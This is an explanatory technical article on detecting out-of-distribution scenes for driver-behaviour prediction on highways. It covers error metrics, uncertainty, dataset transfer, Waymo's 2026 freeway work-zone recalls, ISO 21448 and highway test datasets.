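# Out-of-distribution detection for driver and vehicle behaviour prediction in highway traffic

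## What behaviour prediction models do and when a scene is outside their training data

In automated driving, behaviour prediction means forecasting what the drivers around a vehicle will do over the next few seconds. The software that does this, here called the predictor, is a model trained on recordings of real traffic, and its forecasts can be wrong when a scene differs from those recordings. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising such scenes during the drive. The predictor's own output may not show that a scene is unfamiliar. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) warn in *Forecasting the Past* that a predictor can be both wrong and overconfident in unfamiliar scenes, and the vehicle then plans around a wrong forecast.

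### From sensors to a planned path

The software of an automated vehicle usually runs in sequence. Perception turns camera, radar and laser measurements into a list of nearby objects, each with a position and a recent track. The predictor extends those tracks into the future. The planner then chooses a path for the automated vehicle itself, called the ego vehicle. It uses the forecasts to rule out paths that could end in a collision and picks a safe one from the rest, according to the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025).

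A planner without forecasts could respond only to where other cars are now. *Shifts* (2021), which introduced a large motion-prediction dataset from Yandex's self-driving fleet, explains that this is not enough because a vehicle needs time to change its speed, and sudden changes are uncomfortable or even dangerous for the people inside.

Checks on the sensors do not cover the prediction step. Perception may locate every car to the centimetre while the forecast of what a driver is about to do is still wrong. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that earlier OOD work on automated vehicles concentrated on perception. Because the planner acts on forecasts, a bad one can corrupt the vehicle's control even when every camera frame passes its checks.

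### Manoeuvre classifiers and trajectory predictors

Highway predictors come in two main kinds. One kind, the manoeuvre classifier, predicts whether a car will keep its lane, change left or change right. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one. For each video frame from the last second of traffic, the model receives 18 numbers: the target car's position along and across the road, and its distance along and across the road to each of up to eight neighbours. It outputs one value per manoeuvre, and the highest is the prediction. The prediction covers the next 4 s, and a lane change is defined as happening when the car's centre crosses the lane line.

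Those 4 s are the prediction horizon, which is how far into the future a forecast extends. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) defines the task as estimating the probability of a left change, a right change or no change within the next *h* frames, given everything observed so far. A longer horizon *h* allows an earlier warning, but, as *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) notes, it also makes the prediction less certain, because drivers show fewer cues that far ahead of the manoeuvre.

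A classifier like this doesn't predict when within the 4 s the car will cross, or how sharply. A trajectory predictor does this by forecasting a path as a series of future positions, and the better ones output several paths with a probability for each. The model in *Multimodal Manoeuvre and Trajectory Prediction for Automated Driving on Highways* (Mozaffari, Alipour Sormoli and colleagues, 2023) uses 3 s of motion of the target car and its neighbours, along with the lane markings, to forecast the next 5 s at five positions per second. It produces up to six alternatives, each with a sequence of manoeuvres, the times of the transitions between them, the matching path and a probability.

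On highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, the most probable manoeuvre sequence was right 82% of the time in a test set with equal shares of each manoeuvre. The best of the six predicted sequences was right 96% of the time, so in about 14% of cases the right sequence was on the list but not ranked first. Mozaffari and colleagues therefore had their planner prepare one path for the ego vehicle per predicted sequence. All the paths must begin with the same control inputs, so the vehicle commits only to a first move that is compatible with every predicted sequence.

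### Measuring a forecast's error

Three measures dominate the literature. Write $\hat{y}_{i,t}$ for the predicted position of car $i$ at time step $t$, $y_{i,t}$ for its actual position, $n$ for the number of cars and $T$ for the number of time steps in the horizon. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two over the whole horizon, final displacement error (FDE) is the mean distance at the last step, and root mean squared error (RMSE) takes the squares of the distances at one chosen step, averages them and returns the root:

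$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_{i,t}-y_{i,t}\rVert \qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \hat{y}_{i,T}-y_{i,T}\rVert \qquad \mathrm{RMSE}_t=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \hat{y}_{i,t}-y_{i,t}\rVert^2}$$

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) reports an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.44 m and a final displacement error (FDE) of 1.49 m on highD over 5 s. The model predicts acceleration and rate of turn, then computes positions from a simple model of vehicle motion.

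In this example, a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the right-hand lane. The ego vehicle is 45 m behind it in the left-hand lane, travelling at 40 m/s. The predictor forecasts that the car will keep its lane for 5 s, but the driver starts to cut in after 2 s and reaches the middle of the ego vehicle's lane 2 s later. The example assumes lanes 3.5 m wide, a steady sideways drift and no change in the car's forward speed. The last column of the table gives the constant braking that the ego vehicle would need, starting at that moment, to avoid touching the other car.

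| Time | Predicted sideways position | Actual sideways position | Error | Gap if nobody brakes | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | – | 45 m | 1.1 m/s² |
| 1 s | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 35 m | 1.4 m/s² |
| 2 s | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 25 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 3 s | 0 m | 1.75 m | 1.75 m | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 4 s | 0 m | 3.5 m | 3.5 m | 5 m | 10 m/s² |
| 5 s | 0 m | 3.5 m | 3.5 m | collision at 4.5 s | – |

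With one position per second, the ADE is (0 + 0 + 1.75 + 3.5 + 3.5) / 5 = 1.75 m. With five positions per second it is 1.47 m, so sampling rates matter when comparing papers. The FDE is 3.5 m, and so is the RMSE at 5 s for this single car. The final error is only about 2% of the 150 m the car travels in that time, but it is a whole lane width. An error of 3.5 m along the road would mean the car was about a tenth of a second early or late, and none of the three measures distinguishes that from an error across the road.

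The wrong forecast delays the planner's response. With a correct forecast at the start, the ego vehicle could have braked gently, at 1.1 m/s². Predictors issue new forecasts several times a second, and once the car is visibly drifting, the next forecast will probably include the lane change. But by 3 s the ego vehicle needs three times the braking, and by 4 s it needs about as much as tyres can deliver on dry asphalt.

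Such cases are hard to see in average errors. If this car were in a test set with 99 others whose forecasts were perfect, the ADE would be under 2 cm. The RMSE at 5 s would still be 0.35 m, because squaring gives large errors more weight, but that would also look like an excellent result. Most highway driving is so steady that even a rule with no learning scores well. In the comparison by Mozaffari and colleagues on highD, assuming constant velocity gave an RMSE of 1.73 m at 5 s, against 1.39 m for their model, and a lower error than the model at 1 s.

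For predictors that output several paths, researchers often report minADE, the ADE of the path closest to the actual one. If the predictor in the example had listed the cut-in as a second path with a probability of 2%, its minADE could have been zero even as a planner that follows only the most probable path ran into the same problem.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution scenes

A traffic scene is in-distribution if scenes of its kind are well represented in the predictor's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they are rare or absent there. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) describes this imbalance in public datasets, which contain many straight lanes but few traffic circles. Rarity is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose a cutoff. It also depends on the predictor,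 since one company's training data may include many scenes from a stretch of road that another's lacks.

A scene can be outside the training data but still inside the operational design domain, the conditions that the vehicle's maker designed for. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) show the training data covering only part of this domain. Within the covered part, they mark areas where the model still makes errors because of how it was built or trained. Their example is a traffic-sign detector, but the same distinctions apply to highway behaviour prediction. Deep snow may lie outside the domain, while a left-hand exit may lie inside it but hardly appear in the recordings. An ordinary merge may appear thousands of times, and the model may still have learned it badly.

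Traffic can differ from the training data in two ways, and detecting each takes different evidence. Let $x$ be what the predictor receives and $y$ what the driver does next. In a covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a road may have far more lorries than the recorded ones, while drivers in any given scene behave as before. The model can still fail there because it learned the relation between $x$ and $y$ only where it had data. In a concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so drivers behave differently in the same scene, for instance by accepting much smaller gaps when they change lanes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives an example from traffic-signal control, where the same number of waiting cars can lead to quite different traffic minutes later. A pure concept shift cannot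 be detected from the inputs, only from forecast errors afterwards.

Real changes tend to combine both kinds of shift. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of snow, which alters friction and visibility and also how nearby drivers behave. The everyday labels also don't match the formulas exactly. De Vita and colleagues refer to environmental and behavioural shifts, but they create behavioural shifts by, for example, removing all left turns from the training data and testing on left turns, which changes the inputs as well.

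The comparison of German and Hong Kong highways by De Cristofaro and colleagues shows how hard the separation is in practice. They trained their classifier on data from one place and tested it on data from the other, after mirroring the Hong Kong data to allow for driving on the left. On the Hong Kong test set, the locally trained model reached 75.6% accuracy and the German-trained one 71.9%. On the German test set, the locally trained model reached 85.4% and the Hong Kong-trained one 82.0%. Training on the other place's data therefore lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points in each direction. The abstract reports a larger fall, from 85.4% to 71.9%, because it compares results from different test sets, and the Hong Kong set is harder for every model. When the researchers kept only samples with average speeds between 20 and 30 m/s, to make traffic conditions more similar, the loss shrank to 0.8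 points on the Hong Kong data but grew to 7.4 on the German data. The loss is small and unstable, and the researchers leave open whether driving style or the road scenes caused it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction may be uncertain for two reasons. The first, aleatoric uncertainty, remains even with unlimited data, because drivers in the same situation act differently. *Entropy-Based Uncertainty Modeling for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car at a T-junction that is as likely to turn left as right. On a highway, some drivers closing on a slower lorry with the left lane free will pull out, and others will slow down.

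Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, so more of that data would help reduce it. For example, roadworks may send traffic across the central reservation onto the opposite carriageway. The drivers all follow the cones, and anyone who knows the layout can easily predict what they will do, but a model trained without recordings of such a layout has nothing to base a forecast on.

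One can estimate the two separately by training several copies of a model from different random starting points. Chugh and Dorn use the identity

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}}=\Sigma_{\text{aleatoric}}+\Sigma_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where the aleatoric part is the average spread within each copy's own forecast and the epistemic part is the spread between the copies' mean forecasts. Some invented numbers show how it works. Behind the lorry, three copies each give even odds that the car will be at 0 m or 3.5 m sideways after 5 s. Each copy's variance is 3.06 m², all three means are 1.75 m, and the epistemic part is zero. In the roadworks each copy gives a narrow forecast, with a variance of 0.04 m², but the forecasts centre on 0 m, 1.75 m and 3.5 m. The epistemic part is now 2.04 m² and the total 2.08 m². By total uncertainty the lorry scene ranks higher, although only the roadworks are new to the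 model.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. De Cristofaro's classifier receives 18 numbers, none of which represent turn signals, and a model with access to turn signals could resolve some of the uncertainty that now counts as irreducible. High uncertainty also does not reliably mean a large error. Distelzweig and colleagues found correlations of 0.21 to 0.39 between total uncertainty and prediction error for groups of models on city driving data, and Chugh and Dorn found 0.33 and 0.34 on highD.

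### Novelty, abnormal driving, error and danger

A scene can be new to the model, contain an abnormal manoeuvre (driving that departs from normal traffic behaviour), lead to a large prediction error, or be dangerous. Each of these can occur without the other three, though a wrong-way driver may well cause all four. Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating them as the same thing.

A scene can be novel without being hard to predict or dangerous. For example, a predictor trained only on two- and three-lane roads might be used on a six-lane highway on a quiet morning. The road is new to the model, but all the drivers keep to their lanes at constant speed, the forecasts are right, and the vehicles are far apart.

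A manoeuvre can be abnormal without being out of distribution, poorly predicted or dangerous to the ego vehicle. For example, a driver in a traffic jam may roll along the hard shoulder to the next exit. This breaks the rules, but the training recordings contain many jams in which somebody does it. The car moves slowly in a straight line, as forecast, and an empty lane separates it from the ego vehicle.

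A forecast can have a large error even when the scene is common and the driver is behaving normally. In the earlier example, the car behind the lorry could be 150 m behind the ego vehicle and falling back. If the predictor's top forecast is that the car stays in its lane, and the driver pulls out instead, the forecast is wrong by a full lane, but the ego vehicle does not need to react.

A scene can be dangerous even when it is familiar and the model predicts it correctly. Suppose dense traffic brakes for a queue on a wet road, as it does every weekday. The model forecasts the braking correctly, but the ego vehicle is following too closely to stop in time. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) calls a scenario risky if it appears in the training data but can still end in a collision. It distinguishes risky scenarios from novel ones, which are absent from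 the training data but carry no added risk of collision, and from anomalous ones, which are both absent from the training data and dangerous.

The difference between novelty and error has had the most attention. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it discards wrong predictions, and showed in experiments that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. They call the alternative out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is accurate enough. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the distinction because models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a forecast can be checked only after the events it predicts,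 whereas a monitor can check for novelty immediately. Novelty is therefore worth measuring as a proxy for error, though how well it indicates error needs testing.

Papers on traffic prediction use the term "OOD" for several of the four. Guo and colleagues call a scene OOD once the predictor's errors stop following their usual distribution, and their test scenes include slight changes to a neighbour's track that a human observer would hardly notice. De Vita and colleagues use the same detector for novel scenes (unseen cities and manoeuvres missing from the training data) and dangerous ones (imminent collisions in a highway simulator). A detector that does well on one of these tasks may do poorly on another, so anyone comparing published results has to check first which scenes the researchers labelled as OOD, and why.

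## Why rare highway scenes are a safety problem

A predictor can fail in a rare scene because of what its training data contain. There may be no sign of the failure, and at highway speed the planner may have only a second or two to recover.

### How a forecast fails silently

Recordings of ordinary traffic consist mostly of cars that hold their lane and speed. The highD dataset contains only about one complete lane change for every twenty vehicles, even though lane changes happen every day. Rarer events, such as a work vehicle stopped in a live lane, may not appear at all.

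Training makes the imbalance worse because it adjusts the predictor's parameters to lower the average error over all recorded scenes. Suppose one kind of scene makes up one in 10,000 of these, and better parameters would cut its error from 10 m to 1 m. The average would fall by 0.9 mm. Cutting the error in every other scene by 1 mm would lower the average slightly more, so training would favour that instead. A large network can often do both, but it may do so by memorising a few recordings without learning how such scenes usually unfold. Developers can also train the network on rare scenes more often, but this helps only with the kinds they have recorded.

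The resulting forecasts tend to look sensible even when they are wrong, because the model has learned what normal paths look like. In most recordings, a vehicle stopped in a highway lane is part of a queue and soon moves off. A predictor trained on them may forecast that the stationary work vehicle will move off too, along a smooth path in the middle of its lane. Models with built-in vehicle physics, such as Chugh and Dorn's, also keep their paths close to what a car can physically do, which prevents absurd forecasts but makes failures harder to notice.

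Nor does the reported confidence have to fall. A toy classifier with a single input, the sideways speed *u* of a car in metres per second, shows why. Its probability for a lane change is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=-4+8u$$

In a classifier's training data, drivers who keep their lane have sideways speeds near 0, and drivers who change lanes have speeds near 1 m/s. The classifier assigns a lane-change probability of 2% at the lower speed and 98% at the higher one. A driver then swerves at 1.5 m/s to avoid a strip of tyre and steers back into the same lane. Nobody in the training data moved sideways that fast, yet the classifier puts the probability of a lane change at 99.97%, higher than for a typical lane change in the training data. It calculates the probability from how far the input is from the boundary between the two manoeuvres, and doesn't account for how far the input is from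 the training data.

Real networks have many inputs and curved boundaries, and some become less certain in unfamiliar scenes, but ordinary training does not require this. Predictors that output several paths also have a weakness: the probabilities of those paths usually add up to one, which leaves no probability for the driver doing something else.

The planner then acts on the forecast. The table compares two speeds for an ego vehicle 150 m behind the stationary work vehicle, assuming full braking slows it at 8 m/s².

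| | 50 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time to impact without braking | 10.8 s | 4.2 s |
| Distance needed to stop under full braking | 12 m | 81 m |
| Time left before full braking must begin | 9.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Braking needed if it begins at once | 0.6 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² |

The speed is 2.6 times higher, but the spare time is about five times shorter because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. In the earlier cut-in example, later forecasts would soon have corrected the mistake, but here the model can keep predicting that the stationary vehicle is about to move off. After two seconds of this, even full braking cannot prevent a collision. An emergency brake that reacts to measured distance rather than forecasts would reduce the impact speed, but such systems intervene late by design.

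### How badly highway models transfer

Researchers can measure part of this problem by training a model on one highway dataset and testing it on another. De Candido's (2023) dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, did this with highD and NGSIM, an older set of recordings from busy Californian freeways. The task was to classify how soon a car would change lanes from short time series measurements of the car and its surroundings. De Candido balanced left changes, right changes and lane-keeping cases in each dataset, so a different mix of manoeuvres could not explain the results.

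Before testing any predictor, De Candido checked whether the two datasets differed statistically. One check used the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar samples are within each dataset with how similar they are across the two. For samples $x, x'$ from one dataset, $y, y'$ from the other and a similarity function $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

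With a suitable choice of $k$, the result is zero only if both datasets follow the same distribution. The test found a shift between highD and NGSIM, but none between samples drawn from the same dataset. The other check was to train a classifier to predict which dataset a sample came from. Its accuracy was more than 90% for highD and NGSIM, but about chance level (50%) when both groups of samples came from the same dataset.

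De Candido then trained several kinds of neural network, including convolutional and recurrent ones, and tested each on both datasets. Every model did better on the dataset it was trained on, and switching to the other reduced accuracy by up to 70%. Further training on the second dataset can recover some of the loss, but it can also reduce accuracy on the first. De Candido proposed a training method that lets an engineer choose how to balance accuracy between the two datasets.

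The German–Hong Kong comparison by De Cristofaro and colleagues found a much smaller loss, about 3.5 percentage points. The difference between the two results suggests that transfer depends a good deal on which datasets are paired. The NGSIM recordings date from 2005 and show congested traffic filmed by cameras on tall buildings. Researchers have long complained about noise in the tracks. German motorway traffic filmed by drone differs from the NGSIM traffic in speed, density and measurement quality. Some of the 70% may therefore reflect the cameras and the congestion more than any difference in how people drive. A company that uses the same sensors throughout its fleet would probably see a smaller loss.

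A new dataset is also easier to detect than a rare scene, because the shift affects thousands of samples. De Candido's checks compared large groups of samples, but a monitor in a moving vehicle has to judge one scene at a time, often on a road where everything else is familiar. The transfer results show that highway models can lose much of their accuracy outside their training data, but not how often this happens on a normal trip.

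### Waymo's freeway work zones

The best-documented recent failures in unusual highway scenes come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. They show how an automated vehicle can keep driving at speed in a scene it has misjudged, and how hard such a fault can be to repair, although on the published evidence these failures did not involve behaviour prediction.

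In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that one of its vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway work zone on 11 April 2026, and that five did so on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its vehicles detected and responded to closures.

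On 18 May, seven Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where construction was under way and drove between the cones marking off the adjacent closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The stated defect was that a vehicle might enter a work zone and drive through it at speed, either because it failed to recognise the zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

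The report that NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy only in general terms because Waymo had not finished deploying it. According to an amended version of 2 July, the new software recognises work zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the vehicle when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and made more use of remote assistance. The company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all the affected vehicles had the software by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that public freeway rides returned on 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

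Waymo vehicles began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the vehicles' exposure to closed lanes, so the last three incidents came after another attempted fix.

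Two incidents in particular led California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to act. In one, three vehicles entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were running a traffic break, deliberately slowing all the traffic behind them, when a vehicle tried to pass them. It moved briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the incidents to 5 and 6 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both in the previous week, which would mean 9 November or later. The three Burlingame vehicles may therefore be the same three that Waymo's recall report lists for 9 November.

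On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state, calling its freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the incidents had happened despite corrective measures taken after 18 May. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must now provide evidence that its vehicles can safely detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The company also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

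On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The same day, it filed a second recall for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Waymo had already fixed the intersection problem, but as of 30 November it had no final remedy for the closed lanes, and the vehicles are staying off freeways for now.

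Waymo's explanations concern how its vehicles recognised closures and ranked hazards, not how they predicted other drivers' behaviour. A monitor applied only to the predictor might therefore have raised no alarm in any of these cases. Waymo has not published how many work zones its training data contained, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the scenes were out of distribution for any of its models.

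After the April entries, Waymo introduced measures for freeway closures, but in May its vehicles entered closed lanes by a different route, between cones instead of past ramp signs. It then changed the software, but the entries resumed in October. Freeway work zones have very different layouts, so a fix that works for some may not work for others. The same is likely to apply when developers retrain a predictor on a few examples of a rare scene.

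### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these incidents, the overall safety record is good. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July 2026 study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless vehicles with human drivers in the same areas and years. It found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes per million miles was 68% lower. Waymo's vehicles ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind by other vehicles 40% less often.

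Such a comparison is difficult because companies and human drivers report crashes differently. Companies must report incidents involving automated vehicles to the federal government, including many that no driver would mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Only 22% of the crashes in their data on highly automated vehicles were reportable or possibly reportable. For human drivers, they used crashes that the police had recorded. Since people don't report every reportable crash, this probably makes human drivers look safer than they are, and the real difference may be larger than 68%.

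The 68% figure covers all driverless operation in Waymo's service areas, not just freeways. Public freeway service was less than a year old when the study appeared, so freeways probably account for a modest share of the miles. The study also counts crashes, and the autumn entries into closed lanes caused none. If a vehicle drives through a work zone at speed without crashing, the trip only adds miles to the calculation.

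Even a complete crash count could hide a serious weakness in rare scenes. Suppose one mile in a thousand involves a certain kind of scene, and the automated vehicle crashes there 100 times as often as a human driver, whose crash rate is the same everywhere. Those miles would add 10% of the human crash rate to the vehicle's overall rate. If the vehicle's rate on all other miles were 78% lower than a human driver's, its overall rate would still be 68% lower. These numbers are invented and extreme, but they are consistent with the IIHS result. Waymo's vehicles can be safer than human drivers on average, as the evidence indicates, and still handle particular scenes much worse.

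### Unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles – Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the vehicle's design is inadequate for the situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a faulty memory chip. A predictor that runs exactly as programmed but misjudges a rare scene therefore falls under ISO 21448. In ISO 21448's terms, the weakness in the design is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that expose it are a triggering condition. For example, in the flooded-road recall documented in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the triggering condition was a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

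The standard sorts scenarios by whether the maker knows of them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| Scenario | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | Confirm that the vehicle still handles it safely after changes |
| Known, hazardous | Find the triggering condition, improve the vehicle or restrict its use, then test again |
| Unknown, hazardous | Search for such scenarios and show that the risk from those still undiscovered is acceptably low |
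| Unknown, not hazardous | Nothing directly, though the search will turn some of them up |

Freeway work zones had been a known hazardous scenario for Waymo since at least April 2026, so the November restriction concerns a known problem that several fixes had failed to solve. Targeted testing is well suited to such problems. Unknown scenarios are harder because nobody can write a test for a scene they haven't thought of. Manufacturers look for them by driving long distances on public roads, varying scenes at random in simulation and analysing what happens to vehicles already in use.

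To argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, a maker first sets a limit, for instance that the vehicle should cause no more harm than human drivers do. ISO 21448 does not prescribe a number. The maker then has to show that the vehicle meets the limit, and test driving alone is a slow way to do it. If hazardous events happen at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of driving $d$ kilometres without one is $e^{-\lambda d}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $\lambda$, a test drive without any such event must satisfy

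$$e^{-\lambda d}\le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d\ge\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For a limit of one event per 10 million km, the requirement is 30 million km without an event. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 100 km/h would need about four months to cover that distance. A single event would raise the requirement to about 47 million km. Strictly speaking, the result applies only to the software version tested.

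Test drives can also help estimate how often new kinds of unusual scene will appear. Suppose a fleet logs 20,000 unusual scenes, engineers sort them into kinds, and 300 of the kinds occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, gives a chance of 300/20,000, or 1.5%, that the next unusual scene will be of a kind not yet logged. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the scenes, and it does not measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

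Because the search for unforeseen scenes never ends, ISO 21448 also requires makers to keep monitoring their vehicles after release. An OOD detector can pick out scenes for engineers to examine, and it can make the vehicle drive more cautiously in a scene nobody foresaw. But the detector's misses are also a functional insufficiency, and the maker has to include them in the safety argument.

"Unknown" in the standard also differs from "out-of-distribution". A scene is unknown if the maker's engineers are unaware of it, and out-of-distribution if the predictor's training data contain nothing like it. A hazardous merging pattern may appear in thousands of training recordings without any engineer noticing it, and a detector for unfamiliar scenes will not flag it. Engineers know about wrong-way drivers, however, and can write tests for them even if the training data contain none.

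## Deciding what counts as novel and building a highway test set

Testing an OOD detector requires both familiar and novel scenes. Recordings contain few novel ones, so researchers usually create them by leaving something out of the training data, taking traffic from another dataset or road, altering recorded paths, or simulating abnormal driving. The meaning of "novel" depends on the method, and with any of them a detector can score well for reasons unrelated to novel traffic.

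### Four highway datasets

Most highway research uses three recorded datasets, plus a simulated one for abnormal manoeuvres. The oldest is NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), which the US Federal Highway Administration collected in 2005 for research on traffic simulation. Eight synchronised cameras on a 36-storey building filmed 640 m of US-101 in Los Angeles, and seven cameras on another building filmed a stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, near San Francisco. For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) instead used a drone hovering beside motorways around Cologne. Their institute in Aachen later used the same method for exiD, which covers motorway entries and exits. The simulated dataset, MAAD, comes from *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues, 2021), for which people steered two cars in an adapted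 racing simulator.

| | NGSIM (US-101, I-80) | highD | exiD | MAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording method | Cameras on tall buildings | Drone | Drone | Driving simulator |
| Size | 1.5 hours, 9,206 vehicles | 16.5 hours, 110,000 vehicles | About 16 hours, 69,172 vehicles | 146 sequences of 2.5 to 12.7 s |
| Road | Two sites, 5–6 lanes per direction | Six sites, 2–3 lanes per direction | Seven entries and exits | One straight highway |
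| Positions per second | 10 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Position error | Large in places | Typically under 10 cm | Under 10 cm | No tracking error |
| Main gaps | Free-flowing traffic | Ramps, most traffic jams, night, bad weather | Night, bad weather | Dense traffic, lane map |

NGSIM's tracks are the least accurate. Krajewski and colleagues found that the boxes around its vehicles rarely match their shapes, and that some enclose little but road surface. Errors are especially common where software stitched two cameras' views together. Some cars appear to accelerate impossibly fast, and others to drive through the car they are overtaking because the software has put both in the same lane. A cleaned version of part of the data exists, but according to Krajewski and colleagues, Coifman and Li showed in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (2017)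 that filtering cannot repair many of the errors and that the vehicles need to be tracked again from the original video.

For highD, software located each vehicle in every frame, with a mean error below 3 cm along and across the road compared with hand-drawn labels. The developers then smoothed each track using a model that assumes constant acceleration, which removes jitter but may soften an abrupt swerve. They recorded by drone only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm. Half the vehicles stay in view for less than 13.6 s, so a predictor that needs 3 s of history and 5 s of outcome leaves under 6 s of a typical track to test on. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which searched highD for scenarios relevant to a regulation on automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, notes that highD contains mostly faster traffic.

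exiD adds the ramps that highD lacks, and it comes with detailed lane maps. Its seven sites differ in ways that matter for a test. *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map* (2023) points out that location 0 has two merges in succession, that entering and leaving traffic intertwine at location 1, and that the view of location 4 stops before the end of the acceleration lane.

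The published descriptions of the three recorded sets mention no crashes or work zones. In highD, the most critical moments come mainly from tailgating and risky lane changes. MAAD includes a wrong-way driver who hits oncoming traffic, but it has no work zones either. None of the four could have tested a monitor on the freeway closures that Waymo's vehicles drove into.

### Holding out a manoeuvre or speed range

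The easiest way to make OOD scenes is to remove one kind of driving from the training data and test on it. For example, a developer could train a predictor on highD with the lane changes removed, then check whether the detector flags them. This tests whether the detector can identify driving that is missing from the training data when the road, the camera and most of the traffic stay the same.

Removing every instance of a manoeuvre from the training data takes care. highD contains more than 11,000 lane changes, but only 5,600 take place entirely within view. A filter that detects only complete lane changes would leave about as many partial ones in the training data. Neighbouring vehicles also change lanes, so the filter has to cover every vehicle in a scene, including those whose paths the predictor does not forecast.

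The test can also be too easy. A rule that flags any car moving sideways faster than 0.5 m/s would catch most lane changes without any knowledge of the training data. If a detector does no better than this rule, the test gives little evidence that it can recognise novel behaviour. A detector that catches lane changes may also still miss other novel events, such as a stopped work vehicle.

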